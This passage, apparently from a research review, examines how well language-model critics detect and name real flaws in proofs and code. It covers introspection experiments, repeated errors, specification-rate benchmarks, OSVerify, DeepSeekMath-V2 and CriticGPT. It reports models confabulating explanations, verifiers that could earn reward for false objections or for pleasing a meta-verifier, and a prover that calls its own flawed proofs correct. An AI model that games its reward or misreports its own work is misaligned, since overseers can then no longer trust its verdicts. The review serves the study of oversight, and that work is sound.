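In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated the test with 821 concepts on two openly available models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. They injected the vector at different layers. At the best layer, Qwen reported an injection in 54% of its coherent replies and Llama in 32%. Neither model named the right concept more than 14% of the time at any layer. In trials without an injection (30 with Qwen and 50 with Llama), neither model reported one.

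The wrong guesses suggest that the models often had no information about the injected concept. Qwen named a specific wrong concept 4,733 times, and in 75% of those replies the guess was "apple". This was also Llama's most common wrong guess, at 21%. The wrong guesses were common, concrete and pleasant words, regardless of the injected concept. If the models had partial access to the concept, their mistakes should resemble it, so an injection of "bread" might produce "flour". "Apple" appears to be a default for Qwen, which gives it a probability of 97% when asked simply to name a word.

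Even correct guesses may not show that a model can identify what it has noticed. Injecting a concept makes a model more likely to talk about it, so the model may name the concept for that reason alone. When the researchers stopped the injection before the reply began, Qwen mentioned the right concept far less often. In another test, making the model say the concept's name earlier in the conversation raised correct naming by up to 18 percentage points and detection by up to 11. This suggests that naming and detection depend on partly different processes.

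Some of the apparent detection is a tendency to say yes. At one of the better settings, Qwen also claimed 29% of the time that it felt as though it had hands, and agreed 16% of the time that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It reported injected thoughts more often than either of these, so the tendency doesn't explain everything at that setting. But at many other layers, Qwen was as likely to say that a different model had received an injection as to report one in itself.

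*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* traces noticing an injected concept and naming it to different parts of the network. Gemma 3 27B noticed injections most often when they were made in its middle layers, but it named the concept more reliably the later the layer. Late layers act almost directly on the next word, so adding "bread" there makes the model likely to write "bread" whether or not it has noticed the injection.

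The study also describes how detection may work. By default, a set of "gate" features pushes the model to answer no. Very many other features each respond weakly to particular kinds of disturbance, and together they can switch the gates off. When the researchers reset the gates to their normal state, detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. They then began the model's reply with a statement that it had detected a thought about something, and the model still completed the sentence with the right concept 46% of the time, compared with 58% when the gates were left alone. The model had lost most of its ability to notice the change but still had access to much of the content.

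A model can also have information about where a change occurred when it fails to report the change. Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, showed three smaller models ten words, injected a concept at one of them, and asked which word had changed, if any. The models chose the right word 44% to 66% of the time on average, compared with 10% for guessing among the ten. One group of components affected whether a model reported a change, and another affected which word it chose. When the researchers suppressed the first group, the models tended to answer "none", even if the second group still carried the position. A model that reports no problem may therefore have information about its location that a different question could bring out.

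### Surprise without an explanation

In these experiments, researchers altered the model's activations, which do not appear in the text. *Sleight of Word Benchmark* (Cetoli, 2026) instead altered the model's words as it wrote them. Each time a model wrote "the", a program replaced it with an unrelated word, such as "scarf", and let the model continue. Cetoli tested 19 openly available models, each on 100 simple factual questions with 101 different replacements.

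One measure was **surprisal**, which shows how unexpected a word is to the model. If the model gave the word a probability of *p*, its surprisal is

−ln *p*

A word with a probability of 50% has a surprisal of about 0.7, and one with a probability of 1% has a surprisal of 4.6. Cetoli found that average surprisal was higher just after each replacement than in an untouched answer to the same question. The increase appeared in all 19 models and ranged from 0.06 to 0.54, which corresponds to a drop of 6% to 42% in the typical probability of the models' next words.

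Depending on the model, between 1% and 46% of replies noted that a word was out of place, but fewer than 0.1% overall gave the real cause, which was that a word had been substituted. Far more often, the reply became incoherent or repetitive, or kept returning to the odd word. Models that did comment usually invented an explanation. Gemma 3 27B's explanation was that it had been trying to be playful. When "doormat" appeared in an answer about the alphabet, Qwen2.5-14B attributed it to a typo in the user's question.

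Any model that predicts text well will become less certain after "scarf" turns up in the middle of a sentence, no matter who put it there, so this reaction does not show that all 19 models knew about the tampering. Nobody had told them that tampering was possible, and from what they could see, a typo was a reasonable guess. The more informative result is that the size of the internal disturbance did not predict how often a model commented on the odd word. gpt-oss-20B had the largest rise in surprisal but mentioned the word in only 13% of replies, while Qwen2.5-14B mentioned it in 46% with a rise only a third as large.

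An invented explanation can be worse for a judge than no explanation. A critic that detects something odd in a proof and has to give a reason may give the most familiar complaint, as Qwen did with "apple". Its verdict would be right, but its critique would direct the judge to the wrong line of the proof.

### Models that report nothing

Not every study finds that models can notice changes to their own processing. In *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, Ferrara (2026) altered the activations of eight models with between 0.5 and 15 billion parameters, then asked them whether their computation had changed. Each of these trials was paired with a sham trial, which used the same questions but altered nothing. In the largest set, 11,216 pairs from two of the models, the answers distinguished real changes from sham ones no better than chance (AUROC 0.5007). A smaller test on all eight models was also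 at chance.

The alterations did leave a trace. Ferrara trained probes on the same two models, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B, and the probes detected the change with 95.8% and 75% accuracy, respectively, at the layer where it was made. At the later layers tested, they made no errors on 48 new cases. Yet in the test on all eight models, every usable answer from Qwen was that nothing had changed, while Mistral nearly always answered that something had.

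Qwen's average stated confidence that nothing had changed was 62% when something had changed and 86% when nothing had. This difference was too unreliable to settle individual cases (AUROC 0.65), but its yes-or-no answers showed no difference at all. Asking a critic how confident it is may therefore reveal doubt that its verdict leaves out.

Model size may partly explain the conflict with the concept-injection studies, since Lederman and Mahowald used much larger models. But it can't be the whole explanation, because Zou and colleagues also tested small models. They chose the layer, strength and concepts that gave each model its best results, and they found that random vectors of the same size did not work. Ferrara's alterations, such as scaling part of the activations up or down, did not represent any concept. Models may be able to notice some meaningful disturbances under favorable conditions,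 but not damage in general.

The choice of layer alone can greatly affect how well a model locates a change to its internal processing. Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, asked a 32-billion-parameter model which of nine sentences they had altered internally. It was right 89.6% of the time when they made the change at the first layer, but only 37.7% of the time six layers later. A single success or failure in such a test is therefore weak evidence of what the model can do when the change is made at another layer.

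### Errors that a model repeats

Some errors give a model little or nothing to detect. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, studied self-consistent errors. They had a model answer the same question 15 more times, with some randomness in its choice of words, and counted a wrong answer as a self-consistent error if all 15 new answers meant the same thing as the original. They then tested several ways of telling wrong answers from right ones, on four models and two sets of factual questions. The table shows the range of AUROC scores.

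| What the detector uses | Errors that vary | Errors that the model repeats |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the answer's words | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| The model's own judgment of whether the answer is true | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Disagreement among repeated answers | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| A probe on the model's activations | 0.86–0.92 | 0.69–0.79 |
| The same probe combined with one on a second model | 0.89–0.95 | 0.79–0.88 |

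Disagreement among answers was one of the best signals for ordinary errors but about as good as guessing, or worse, for repeated ones. This is expected, since a repeated error produces no disagreement. The drop for probes is more worrying because it suggests that the model's activations separate repeated errors from facts less clearly, so the problem isn't just that the model fails to report what it has detected.

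In families of models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, errors that varied became much rarer as the models grew, but the number of repeated errors stayed about the same or rose slightly. Repeated errors therefore make up a growing share of larger models' mistakes. *The Detectability Gap* (2026) also finds that repeated errors are harder to detect, both from agreement between answers and from signals within a single answer.

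A critic that solves the problem again will probably also miss repeated errors if it is a copy of the model that made them, because it is likely to get the same wrong answer and treat the match as confirmation. A different model is more likely to catch them. Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same mistake on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. This is why adding a probe on a second model helped. It is also a reason to be cautious about debates between two copies of one model, because if both are confidently wrong in the same way, the debate has no suspicion to develop. *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) concludes that the most direct way to catch such errors is to compare the answer with outside evidence.

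### From altered activations to flawed arguments

Concept injection makes a model's processing abnormal without changing the text it reads. When a model reads a flawed argument, the text is wrong but the processing is normal. A plausible false step may cause no internal disturbance, especially if someone wrote it to be convincing, while an unfamiliar but valid method might cause a large one. The injection studies show that a language model can notice something without knowing what it is, but not how often this happens when a model reads a bad proof.

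It is also risky to assume that a model knows whatever a probe can read from its activations. A probe is trained on many labeled examples, so it can learn to use patterns that the model itself never relies on. Rubin and colleagues trained a probe to identify which of nine sentences they had altered in an untrained network with random weights. The probe was right 37% of the time, compared with 11% when its training labels were shuffled. The alteration had left traces as it passed through the layers, but nobody would say that the network knew which sentence had changed.

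To find out whether a model uses a signal, researchers can change the signal and see whether the model's behavior changes. The line break in the trivia experiment passed this test, because restoring its activations restored much of the model's ability to judge its answers. Kumaran and colleagues found other positions nearby where a probe could predict the verdict, but restoring the activations there had no effect. For errors in longer reasoning, *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* describes four attempts to correct mistakes by intervening on the signal its probe found. All four failed, and in one of them the model's output became incoherent. People could still use such a signal to tell when an answer needs checking. But if the model doesn't use it, asking the model to explain its doubts is unlikely to turn the signal into a critique.

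## How often do models name the real flaw, and how is that checked?

Suppose an expert has noted a flaw in each of 100 proofs, and a model reviews the proofs without seeing the notes. The model rejects 80 of the 100 proofs, and for 52 it also names the flaw the expert found. Its detection rate is therefore 80% and its specification rate is 52%. For the other 28 rejected proofs, it gives a wrong reason or none. A study that recorded only verdicts would count all 80 rejections as successes, even though the model's reasons would not help a judge find the flaw in those 28 proofs.

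A critic can inflate its specification rate by listing more issues. Suppose one lists ten issues for each of 100 proofs and includes the expert's flaw in 75 of the lists. Its 75% rate looks much better than the 52% of a model that gave one reason for each of its 80 rejections. But a judge who checked the critic's 1,000 issues in random order would need about 13 checks for each of the expert's flaws, compared with about 1.5 for the other model. The critic may not even have followed the proofs. If each proof has 12 steps and one is faulty, picking ten steps at random will include the faulty one 83% of the time.

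Researchers can detect this by counting false alarms. If they mix in correct proofs, the ten-issue critic will reject all of them. They can also count its unfounded complaints. Without either number, readers can learn little from a specification rate about how useful the critic would be.

### Four ways to check a stated flaw

The most direct test compares a critique with an expert's annotation, which records where the flaw is and why it is a flaw. This requires someone with the right expertise to read every work closely, and it credits only flaws that the expert found. Researchers can avoid some of this work by planting the flaws themselves. *Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning* (2026), a study of how models reason about security holes in code, inserts known errors into valid reasoning and tests whether a judge detects them, because nobody has labeled the errors in such reasoning. But planted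 flaws may not look natural, as Leike warned.

In a simpler test, the model gives the number of the first faulty step. This is easy to score, but it measures whether the model can find the flaw rather than whether it can explain it. A model can pick the right step for a bad reason or by luck, and a random guess in a ten-step proof is right one time in ten. The first error also may not be the one that matters.

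*AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model trying to prove that, of all closed curves around a given area, the circle has the shortest perimeter. In step 5, the model mixed up two sign conventions, which is easy to fix. In step 9, it concluded that the circle is the shortest because only a circle meets a condition that any shortest curve must meet. This doesn't follow unless a shortest curve exists, which the proof never shows. The same reasoning would prove that 1 is the largest whole number, since squaring any larger number gives a bigger one and so rules it out. If a test scored critics only on finding the first error, a critic that pointed out the sign slip would pass, and one that found the fatal gap instead would fail.

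A witness, meaning an input that makes a program fail, can confirm a flaw without an annotation. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), a collection of flawed solutions, includes a program that should print the heights of the three tallest of ten mountains but skips any height equal to the one before it. In an argument defending the program, GPT-4 picked out this faulty check but called it unnecessary and wrongly concluded that it does no harm. If the three tallest mountains are 900, 900 and 800 meters high, the program prints only 900 and 800, and anyone can run it on that input to confirm the flaw.

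Many flaws have no witness of this kind. If a proof asserts a true statement without justifying it, no counterexample to that statement exists. A test can also reject correct work because the test itself is faulty. *VerifierBench* (2026) examines programs that models wrote to check the work of AI agents, including a close look at 16 that had rejected correct work. Some rejected a permitted way of writing the answer, and others rejected the use of permitted tools. Half of the 16 had never given a correct example a full pass during the model's own trial runs. The researchers chose these programs because of their failures, so the sample doesn't show how common the problem is.

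The last option is to have a second model grade the critique. If this grader has an expert's annotation, it only needs to compare the critique with the annotation. Kong and colleagues' grader agreed with human experts 96.7% of the time on this task. Without an annotation, the grader must judge whether the flaw is real, which is the original problem.

Even strong graders make different mistakes. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) tested how well models check whether an agent's work meets each requirement on a list. Some graders accepted partial evidence as complete, and some added requirements that were not on the list. The mistakes of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 overlapped by an average of only 16% on research tasks and 21% on coding tasks. A critic's score may therefore depend on which model grades it. The low overlap also suggests that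 different graders could correct many of one another's mistakes.

### Verdicts and reasons on the same solutions

Most experiments on overseeing AI record whether the judge reached the right verdict, not whether the judge found the real problem. Recchia and colleagues built *FindTheFlaws* to allow both measurements. It has five datasets, with flaws from different sources:

- **Modified TheoremQA** has 95 problems, mostly in mathematics and science. GPT-4 planted an error in an expert's solution to each, and the researchers reviewed and corrected the results.
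- **GPQA Diamond Plus** has 191 difficult science questions. For most of them, experts revised a misleading solution so that it would fool a non-expert.
- **Adversarial MedQA** has GPT-4's own answers to medical exam questions, most of them wrong, with comments from clinicians. The results below use the 222 questions with the most reliable labels.
- **CELS** has 452 model-written arguments about law, surgery and the artificial language Lojban. Experts judged every sentence.
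- **Python650** has 648 programs, about half of them with a bug, and arguments for and against each program.

The researchers tested five models from 2024 and early 2025. Each model gave a verdict and described any errors it found, and a Claude model compared that description with the expert's annotation. In the first two datasets, the annotation marks only where the first error occurs, so the comparison checks only whether the locations match. In the other datasets, the comparison also checks the explanation.

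The largest differences appeared on GPQA Diamond Plus, where Claude 3.5 Sonnet rejected 95.8% of the flawed solutions but located the annotated error in only 53.4%. It also rejected 62% of the correct solutions. A model that rejects correct solutions that often will also reject many flawed ones without detecting an error, so the 42-point difference shouldn't all be counted as flaws that the model detected but couldn't state.

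The same figures help separate suspicion from detection. If Claude 3.5 Sonnet rejected every solution whose error it located, it also rejected 91% of the flawed solutions whose error it did not locate, compared with 62% of correct solutions. On the same assumption, the figures for OpenAI's o3-mini are 89% and 45%. Both models therefore seem to have responded to something in the flawed solutions besides the errors they located. They may have solved the question themselves and got a different answer, since every flawed solution in this dataset argues for a wrong one. They may also have found real errors that the experts had not marked.

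*AdvancedMathBench* provides similar evidence for newer models and harder material. It includes 888 proofs that models wrote for undergraduate and doctoral exam problems. Kong and colleagues kept proofs on which a model's repeated verdicts differed, so the proofs are harder to judge than typical ones. To avoid the difficulty with first errors, experts read each proof as a whole. They recorded the first **fatal** error, which breaks the argument, and any **recoverable** errors before it, which a small correction would fix. They also explained in a comment what was wrong.

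Eleven models judged every proof four times. A grader then compared each review of a flawed proof with the expert's annotation and gave it a score:

- 1 for finding all the relevant errors without a significant false alarm
- 0.75 for finding the fatal error but missing a recoverable one or adding a few false alarms
- 0.5 for rejecting the proof with a poor match to the expert's reasons
- 0 for accepting the proof

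GPT-5.5, at its highest reasoning setting, rejected 73.3% of the flawed proofs and scored an average of 55.1 out of 100. Because a rejection for the wrong reason still gets half a point, this average is consistent with the model having named the flaw in anywhere from 37% to 73% of the proofs. The figure is 37% if every rejection scored either 1, for matching the expert's reasons, or 0.5. It is 73%, which is every proof the model rejected, if almost all the rejections scored 0.75, for finding the main error.

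The table compares the rates. For *FindTheFlaws*, it shows the model that identified the most annotated flaws in each dataset. For *AdvancedMathBench*, it gives the range of rates consistent with the average score, assuming the two published scores count the same rejections.

| What the model judged | Model | Flawed items rejected | Annotated flaw identified | Correct items rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
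| TheoremQA solutions (location only) | o3-mini | 99% | 75% | 23% |
| GPQA solutions (location only) | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 92% | 65% | 42% |
| Medical answers | o3-mini | 78% | 66% | 0% |
| Arguments about programs | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 90% | 61% | 22% |
| Sentences about law | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 86% | 82% | 8% |
| Sentences about surgery | o3-mini | 85% | 82% | 6% |
| Sentences about Lojban | o3-mini | 90% | 72% | 33% |
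| Advanced proofs | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 71% | 41–71% | 22% |
| Advanced proofs | GPT-5.5 | 73% | 37–73% | 21% |
| Advanced proofs | Claude Opus 4.8 | 38% | 32–38% | 4% |

The two rates differ by only three or four points for sentences about law and surgery. The models judged each of these sentences separately, so they never had to search a long argument for the faulty part. Once a model had flagged the right sentence, it could nearly always explain what was wrong with it. This fits the multiplication example, where testing each line separately located the error. The comparison is only suggestive, because the other datasets also cover different subjects.

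Lojban is an exception. Claude 3.5 Sonnet flagged 91% of the flawed sentences but explained only 55% correctly, even though it too was judging one sentence at a time. Bad annotations probably don't explain the gap, since a human expert who judged a sample of the sentences scored 87% on both measures. Dividing a work into parts helps a model locate a flaw, but the models may have known too little Lojban to say which rule a sentence broke.

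A low specification rate can also come from poor detection. On the legal sentences, o3-mini identified only 46% of the annotated flaws, but it had flagged only 49% of the flawed sentences, so it named the flaw in nearly all the sentences it flagged. Asking it more about the reasons for its verdicts would have helped very little, because most of the flaws it failed to name were in sentences it had not flagged.

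Claude Opus 4.8 shows the same pattern on advanced proofs. It accepted most of the flawed proofs, but at least 85% of its rejections must have been based on the main annotated error, and it wrongly rejected fewer than 4% of the correct proofs. GPT-5.5 caught nearly twice as many flawed proofs but wrongly rejected about six times as many correct ones. Kong and colleagues examined 95 of GPT-5.5's mistaken rejections and attributed 94 to excessive strictness, such as penalizing a proof for leaving out a routine step.

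Of 112 flawed proofs that GPT-5.5 had accepted, 51 had an unjustified leap as their main problem and 14 had an incomplete argument. Together these make up 58%, consistent with the earlier finding that omissions are especially hard to detect. Another 11 proofs just cited the wrong earlier step. The experts labeled a proof as flawed even if its only errors were recoverable, so the detection rates in this test partly reflect how strictly a model judges small errors.

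### Limiting false alarms

Someone with thousands of AI-written proofs and only a few experts to read them may care most about not discarding correct ones. Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026) study this situation in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*. They limit the share of valid solutions that a system may reject, to 5% for example, and measure how many invalid ones it can reject within that limit. A critic that lists ten issues for every solution would fail this test because it would reject the valid ones too.

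The OSVerify system separates finding errors from checking them. A model splits the solution into two parts and may split each part again. It examines the whole solution and every part, and lists possible errors. In a second prompt, a model gets each proposed error with the full solution and classifies the error as not real, minor or substantial. The system repeats this check 16 times and rejects the solution if any one error gets enough votes for "substantial", so every rejection comes with a stated flaw.

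The researchers compared this with a simpler method that asks the same model 16 times whether the whole solution is valid. They used fairly weak models to simulate checking problems that are too hard for the checker to solve. The table shows how many invalid solutions gpt-oss-120b rejected when allowed to wrongly reject at most 5% of the valid ones.

| Test | Invalid solutions | Votes on the whole solution | Votes on proposed errors |
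|---|---|---|---|
| Putnam university competition | 58 | 38% | 70% |
| Hard2Verify, competition-style proofs | 163 | 69% | 85% |
| First Proof, research-level problems | 59 | 36% | 58% |

Raising the number of votes on the whole solution from 16 to 64 barely changed the results on the Putnam and First Proof problems. OSVerify also did better when both methods used the same amount of text, so extra computation alone does not explain the improvement.

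Saunders and colleagues found the opposite for summaries in 2022, when choosing answers by plain verdict worked better than choosing them by critique. The two results are only loosely comparable, because the 2022 model had trained on thousands of human verdicts and OSVerify's model had no such training for this task. But on these problems, a model that states possible flaws and checks them gives better verdicts than one that only votes.

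Nie and colleagues offer the familiar explanation that checking a stated error is easier than finding it. On First Proof, gpt-oss-120b separated valid from invalid solutions with an AUROC of 0.68, and substantial errors from minor or imaginary ones with an AUROC of 0.90. The higher score for errors supports their explanation, but the size of the difference is uncertain because the two figures cover different items and another model, GPT-6 Astra, labelled the individual errors.

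OSVerify's rates measure how often it detects that a solution is flawed, not how often it names the real flaw. A rejection counts as correct whenever the solution is invalid, even if the error that triggered it is imaginary and the real one went unnoticed. The limit on false rejections offers some reassurance, because a system that often confirmed imaginary errors would also reject valid solutions. But it doesn't show how many of the rejections behind the 70% Putnam figure were made for the right reason.

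The researchers also used the same solutions to set the number of votes needed for rejection and to measure the results. In practice, nobody would know in advance which solutions were valid. The result held up in a fairer test, where they set the threshold using 100 other valid solutions. OSVerify then rejected 45 of the 58 invalid Putnam solutions and 2 of the 50 valid ones.

The clearest evidence that the system can name real flaws comes from tests on research papers. Nie and colleagues ran it with stronger models on 11 mathematical preprints from OpenAI and found significant mistakes in every one. Experts confirmed the mistakes, though the main conclusions still held after corrections. The system also found an error that human readers and 12 rounds of AI review had missed. The error was in a draft proof of the Manin constant conjecture, a problem in number theory that had been open for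 more than 50 years.

We can't calculate a specification rate from these successes because nobody knows how many flaws the papers contain. Nie and colleagues note that earlier AI checkers also found genuine errors in published papers, but with low precision, meaning many of their other complaints were false alarms.

### Requiring a witness

*Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* uses no expert annotations, and its method is meant for problems so difficult that nobody can supply a reliable answer key. Eight models wrote mathematical questions and answered one another's. The model that wrote a question then either accepted another model's answer or criticized it. Each critique had to include a witness that someone could check by reading only a short part of the answer.

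Critics could also object that an answer was too obscure to check by pointing to an important claim without a justification or a symbol without a definition. This let them report omissions, which may have no counterexample. They only had to show that the omission prevented anyone from checking the answer, even if the missing step could be filled in.

A panel of the other models judged each critique. If they disagreed, a person with a master's degree or doctorate in mathematics or computer science decided. The rules required a critique to identify the actual flaw. If a critic called a proof circular when the problem was a missing case, the judges were to reject the critique, even though the proof was wrong. Under this rule, a model would get no credit for the 28 rejections in the opening example that were explained wrongly or not at all.

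The critics challenged 618 of 1,819 answers, and 593 of the challenges (96%) succeeded. This percentage measures how often a challenge was right, not how many of the flaws the critics found. The equivalent figure in the opening example is 65%, because 52 of the 80 rejections gave the right reason.

Several features of the test made a high success rate easier to reach. The weaker models made many mistakes for critics to find. Each critic had written the question and its own answer, which had already survived criticism from all the other models. It could compare that answer with the one it was critiquing, and could review and revise its critique up to five times before submitting it. A critique with several complaints succeeded if one of them identified a significant error. The judges could reject critiques with too many complaints, but the researchers saw no such cases.

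The researchers estimated how many flaws the critics had missed by looking for contradictions. If two answers to the same question are incompatible, at least one is wrong. They used GPT-5.4 to compare 3,779 pairs of answers that no critic had disproved, and it classified 160 of them (4.2%) as incompatible. The rate was between 14% and 18% in pairs that included an answer from GPT-3.5, but no higher than 0.4% among the four strongest models. This method can't find every missed flaw, because two models may make the same mistake.

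One published case shows that a weak judge can misread even a simple dispute. An answer called the Hilbert-Schmidt norm the "trace norm", which is a different quantity. The critic pointed this out, and the answering model admitted the error. GPT-3.5, one of the judges, voted against the critique on the grounds that the answering model had acknowledged its mistake. Every other judge upheld the critique, but a person had to decide because the vote was not unanimous.

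### When a correct critique misses the annotated flaw

A long proof or program may contain several real flaws, and an expert may record only one. Suppose experts reread the 28 rejections in the opening example that did not match the notes, and find that ten name a different but genuine flaw. The model has then named a real flaw in 62 proofs rather than 52, and only 18 of its rejections lack a good reason. A rate based on matching the notes will therefore usually be too low, though it can be too high if the grader accepts a vague critique as a match.

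Recchia and colleagues tried to measure how much this affects their results. They gave a model the correct and flawed versions of each solution, labeled as such, and asked it to name the first error. This should be easy because the model can compare the two. Its answers agreed with the experts for 93% of the TheoremQA solutions but only 74% of the GPQA solutions. Much of the remaining 26% is probably disagreement about which misleading statement counts as the first real error. If so, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 65% on GPQA is close to the highest score to be expected, and most of its apparent shortfall comes from the annotations.

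Human experts disagree as well. On the medical answers, another clinician's criticisms matched the annotation only 34% of the time, about half of o3-mini's rate. The hardest case was a set of arguments that reached the right verdict about a program through faulty reasoning. Two programmers reviewed each argument, and usually only one noticed a flaw. Their comments matched 26% of the time, while the models scored between 7% and 24%. With so little agreement between people, we can't tell from these low scores whether the models missed the flaws or found different ones.

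One solution is for experts to judge every reported flaw, whether or not it matches their notes, as in the intended-flaw test of 2022. This takes more work, because each new critic produces new complaints to check. It also rewards critics for finding trivial faults, so the experts need to record how serious each flaw is, as Kong and colleagues did by separating fatal errors from recoverable ones.

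Annotations can also miss a flaw completely. Hard2Verify originally labeled 42 of its 200 solutions as valid. Nie and colleagues re-examined them and found five that were invalid, which a human expert confirmed. Four contained a false step, and the fifth left out a necessary part of the proof.

In one of the five, the problem concerns a rectangle divided into smaller rectangles, no three of which share a corner. The solution includes the false claim that every cut must run all the way across, which would leave parallel strips. A counterexample is a 2-by-2 square cut in half horizontally, with only the lower half divided into two unit squares. The vertical cut stops at the center of the square, which is a corner of only two rectangles. No three rectangles share a corner, but the pieces are not parallel strips.

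Anyone can check this witness, including the experts who had approved the solution. Without it, a critic that found the flaw would have looked mistaken. A perfect critic would have rejected all five solutions, 12% of those labeled valid, and so would have failed a test that allowed it to reject at most 5% of them.

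## Can training, or reading a model's activations, bring out the unstated flaw?

A model may detect more flaws than it names because its training never rewarded it for naming them. Developers can change the training to reward naming flaws, or they can leave the model as it is and try to read the unstated flaws from its activations.

### Rewarding the reasons as well as the score

As described earlier, the verifier in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, at first earned its reward for its score alone. A model wrote proofs for competition problems, and mathematical experts scored a sample of them. A complete proof got 1, a sound proof with minor errors or omissions got 0.5, and a fatally flawed one got 0. The verifier then read each proof, listed any issues and gave its own score. If its reply had the right format, its reward was

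1 − |s′ − s|

where *s* is the expert's score and *s′* is the verifier's.

Suppose a proof divides by zero in line 9, so the expert scores it 0. The verifier also scores it 0, but its only objection is that an induction lacks a base case, although line 2 gives one. The verifier receives the full reward of 1, and training reinforces the whole reply, including the false objection.

DeepSeek's remedy was meta-verification, the second check introduced earlier. Experts graded the verifier's reports as 0, 0.5 or 1, depending on whether the issues existed and justified the score. DeepSeek used these grades to train a meta-verifier, which reads the problem, the proof and the report, lists any faults in the report and grades it. The verifier's reward then became

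format × score reward × meta-verifier's grade

where "format" is 1 for a correctly formatted reply and 0 otherwise. Because the terms multiply, a zero in any of them cancels the whole reward. If the meta-verifier notices the base case in line 2 and grades the report 0, the verifier now earns nothing for its correct score.

On proofs set aside for validation, the average grade of the verifier's reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while its scores stayed as accurate as before. This is consistent with a verifier that could already state many of the flaws but had never been rewarded for doing so. However, the same meta-verifier supplied both the training reward and the grades, so the verifier may partly have learned to write reports that the meta-verifier accepts, whether or not they are true. The average also includes correct proofs, which have no flaw to state, so it isn't a specification rate.

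The meta-verifier had the same loophole. Its reward depended on the grade it gave, not on the faults it listed, so it could reject a bad report for an invented reason and still earn full reward. DeepSeek relies on the meta-verifier's task being easier than the verifier's.

The model that wrote the proofs had a similar weakness. When DeepSeek asked it for a proof and an assessment in one reply, it tended to call the proof correct even when the verifier could easily find flaws. DeepSeek therefore based 76% of the reward on the proof and 24% on the assessment, which had to give the right score and justify it soundly. A model that writes a worthless proof but correctly explains the flaw earns 0.24, while one that calls the same proof complete earns nothing. For a proof with minor errors, the total is 0.62 with an accurate assessment and at most 0.50 with a false claim of completeness. DeepSeek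 reports, without giving a count, that when the trained model could not fully solve a problem, it typically identified the genuine issues in its proof.

In the last two rounds of training, DeepSeek replaced the experts' scores with automatic ones. The verifier examined each proof many times, and the meta-verification step used a vote to confirm or reject each reported issue. A proof got the lowest score if enough reports giving that score were confirmed, and it counted as correct if no reported issue was confirmed. DeepSeek says the automatic scores agreed well with expert judgment.

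This procedure could go wrong for flaws that a model detects but can't state. Suppose the verifier rightly rejects a proof several times, but always for a reason that fails the check. The procedure then labels the proof correct, and training rewards the next version of the verifier for accepting it. This would close the gap between detecting and stating the flaw by teaching the model to stop detecting it.

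### An earlier critic for code

More than a year earlier, OpenAI had used people to check a critic model's reasons. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024) describes CriticGPT, a model based on GPT-4 that reviews code written by ChatGPT. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into the code and explained each one as if they had caught it in a review. To keep the bugs hard to find, OpenAI asked them to make sure that an existing critic model missed each one in at least one of three attempts.

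The contractors then ranked three model-written critiques alongside one based on their own notes. A reward model was trained to predict these rankings, and CriticGPT was trained to score well on that model. Knowing where the bug was helped the contractors distinguish a critique that identified it from one that only sounded convincing. They agreed with one another less when they ranked critiques of unaltered code, and critics trained only on those rankings did much worse.

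Leike worried that when flaws are planted, a model might detect the tampering instead of the flaw. McAleese and colleagues tested this by training discriminators to tell altered code from the original. Small models did poorly, but larger ones did steadily better, so the worry remains for stronger models.

CriticGPT caught more of the inserted bugs than contractors who typically spent about 50 minutes on each review. The researchers estimated that matching it without the special training would take a model initially trained with about 30 times as much computing power. But critiques that made more claims were more likely both to catch the bug and to include an invented or trivial one, and models that invented more bugs also caught more real ones.

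To control this trade-off, the researchers had the critic write 28 critiques of each answer, repeatedly forcing it to quote another passage and comment on it. They kept the critique with the highest value of

*r* + *λh*

where *r* is the reward model's score, *h* is the number of quoted passages, and *λ* sets how much length counts. For example, suppose a critique with two comments scores 2.0 and one with five comments scores 1.4. If *λ* is 0.1, the short critique wins by 2.2 to 1.9. If *λ* is 0.3, the long one wins by 2.9 to 2.6. The researchers could choose a setting without retraining the critic, but they did not know which would be best for training other models.

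Adding a person improved the balance between completeness and invented bugs. Contractors who started from CriticGPT's comments often deleted some and occasionally added their own. Their reviews were more complete than those of people working alone and contained fewer invented bugs than CriticGPT's.

CriticGPT also found problems outside code. McAleese and colleagues ran it on ChatGPT answers that a first reviewer had called flawless, and had people recheck the ones it flagged. In 24% of these cases, the person rechecking agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. When people rechecked "flawless" answers without critiques, they gave similarly poor ratings to only 6%. The critic was therefore useful for choosing which answers to recheck, even though about three quarters of those it flagged did not get a much lower rating.

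### Right labels for the wrong reasons

Like DeepSeek, several later systems use models to do the checking. OSVerify, described earlier, does this when it reviews a proof, not during training. Another approach trains a verifier to label every step of a solution. This makes it locate the flaw, but it can label step 5 "incorrect" without stating what is wrong there.

Labeling steps by hand is expensive. Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025), in *ScalePRM*, note that one widely used collection needed 800,000 human labels to cover 12,000 problems. They instead had a model check each solution 16 times and took a majority vote on each step. For each solution, they picked one check that agreed with the majority on every step, and they trained a smaller verifier on these checks.

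They compared this with giving the model the correct final answer while it checked the steps. The model then tended to approve flawed steps if the solution's final answer was right and reject sound steps if it was wrong. Many of its labels would still be correct, because a right answer often follows from sound steps, but they would be based on the answer rather than the step. The same tendency led GPT-6 Astra to give full marks to the nonsensical solution about Jeff's trucks.

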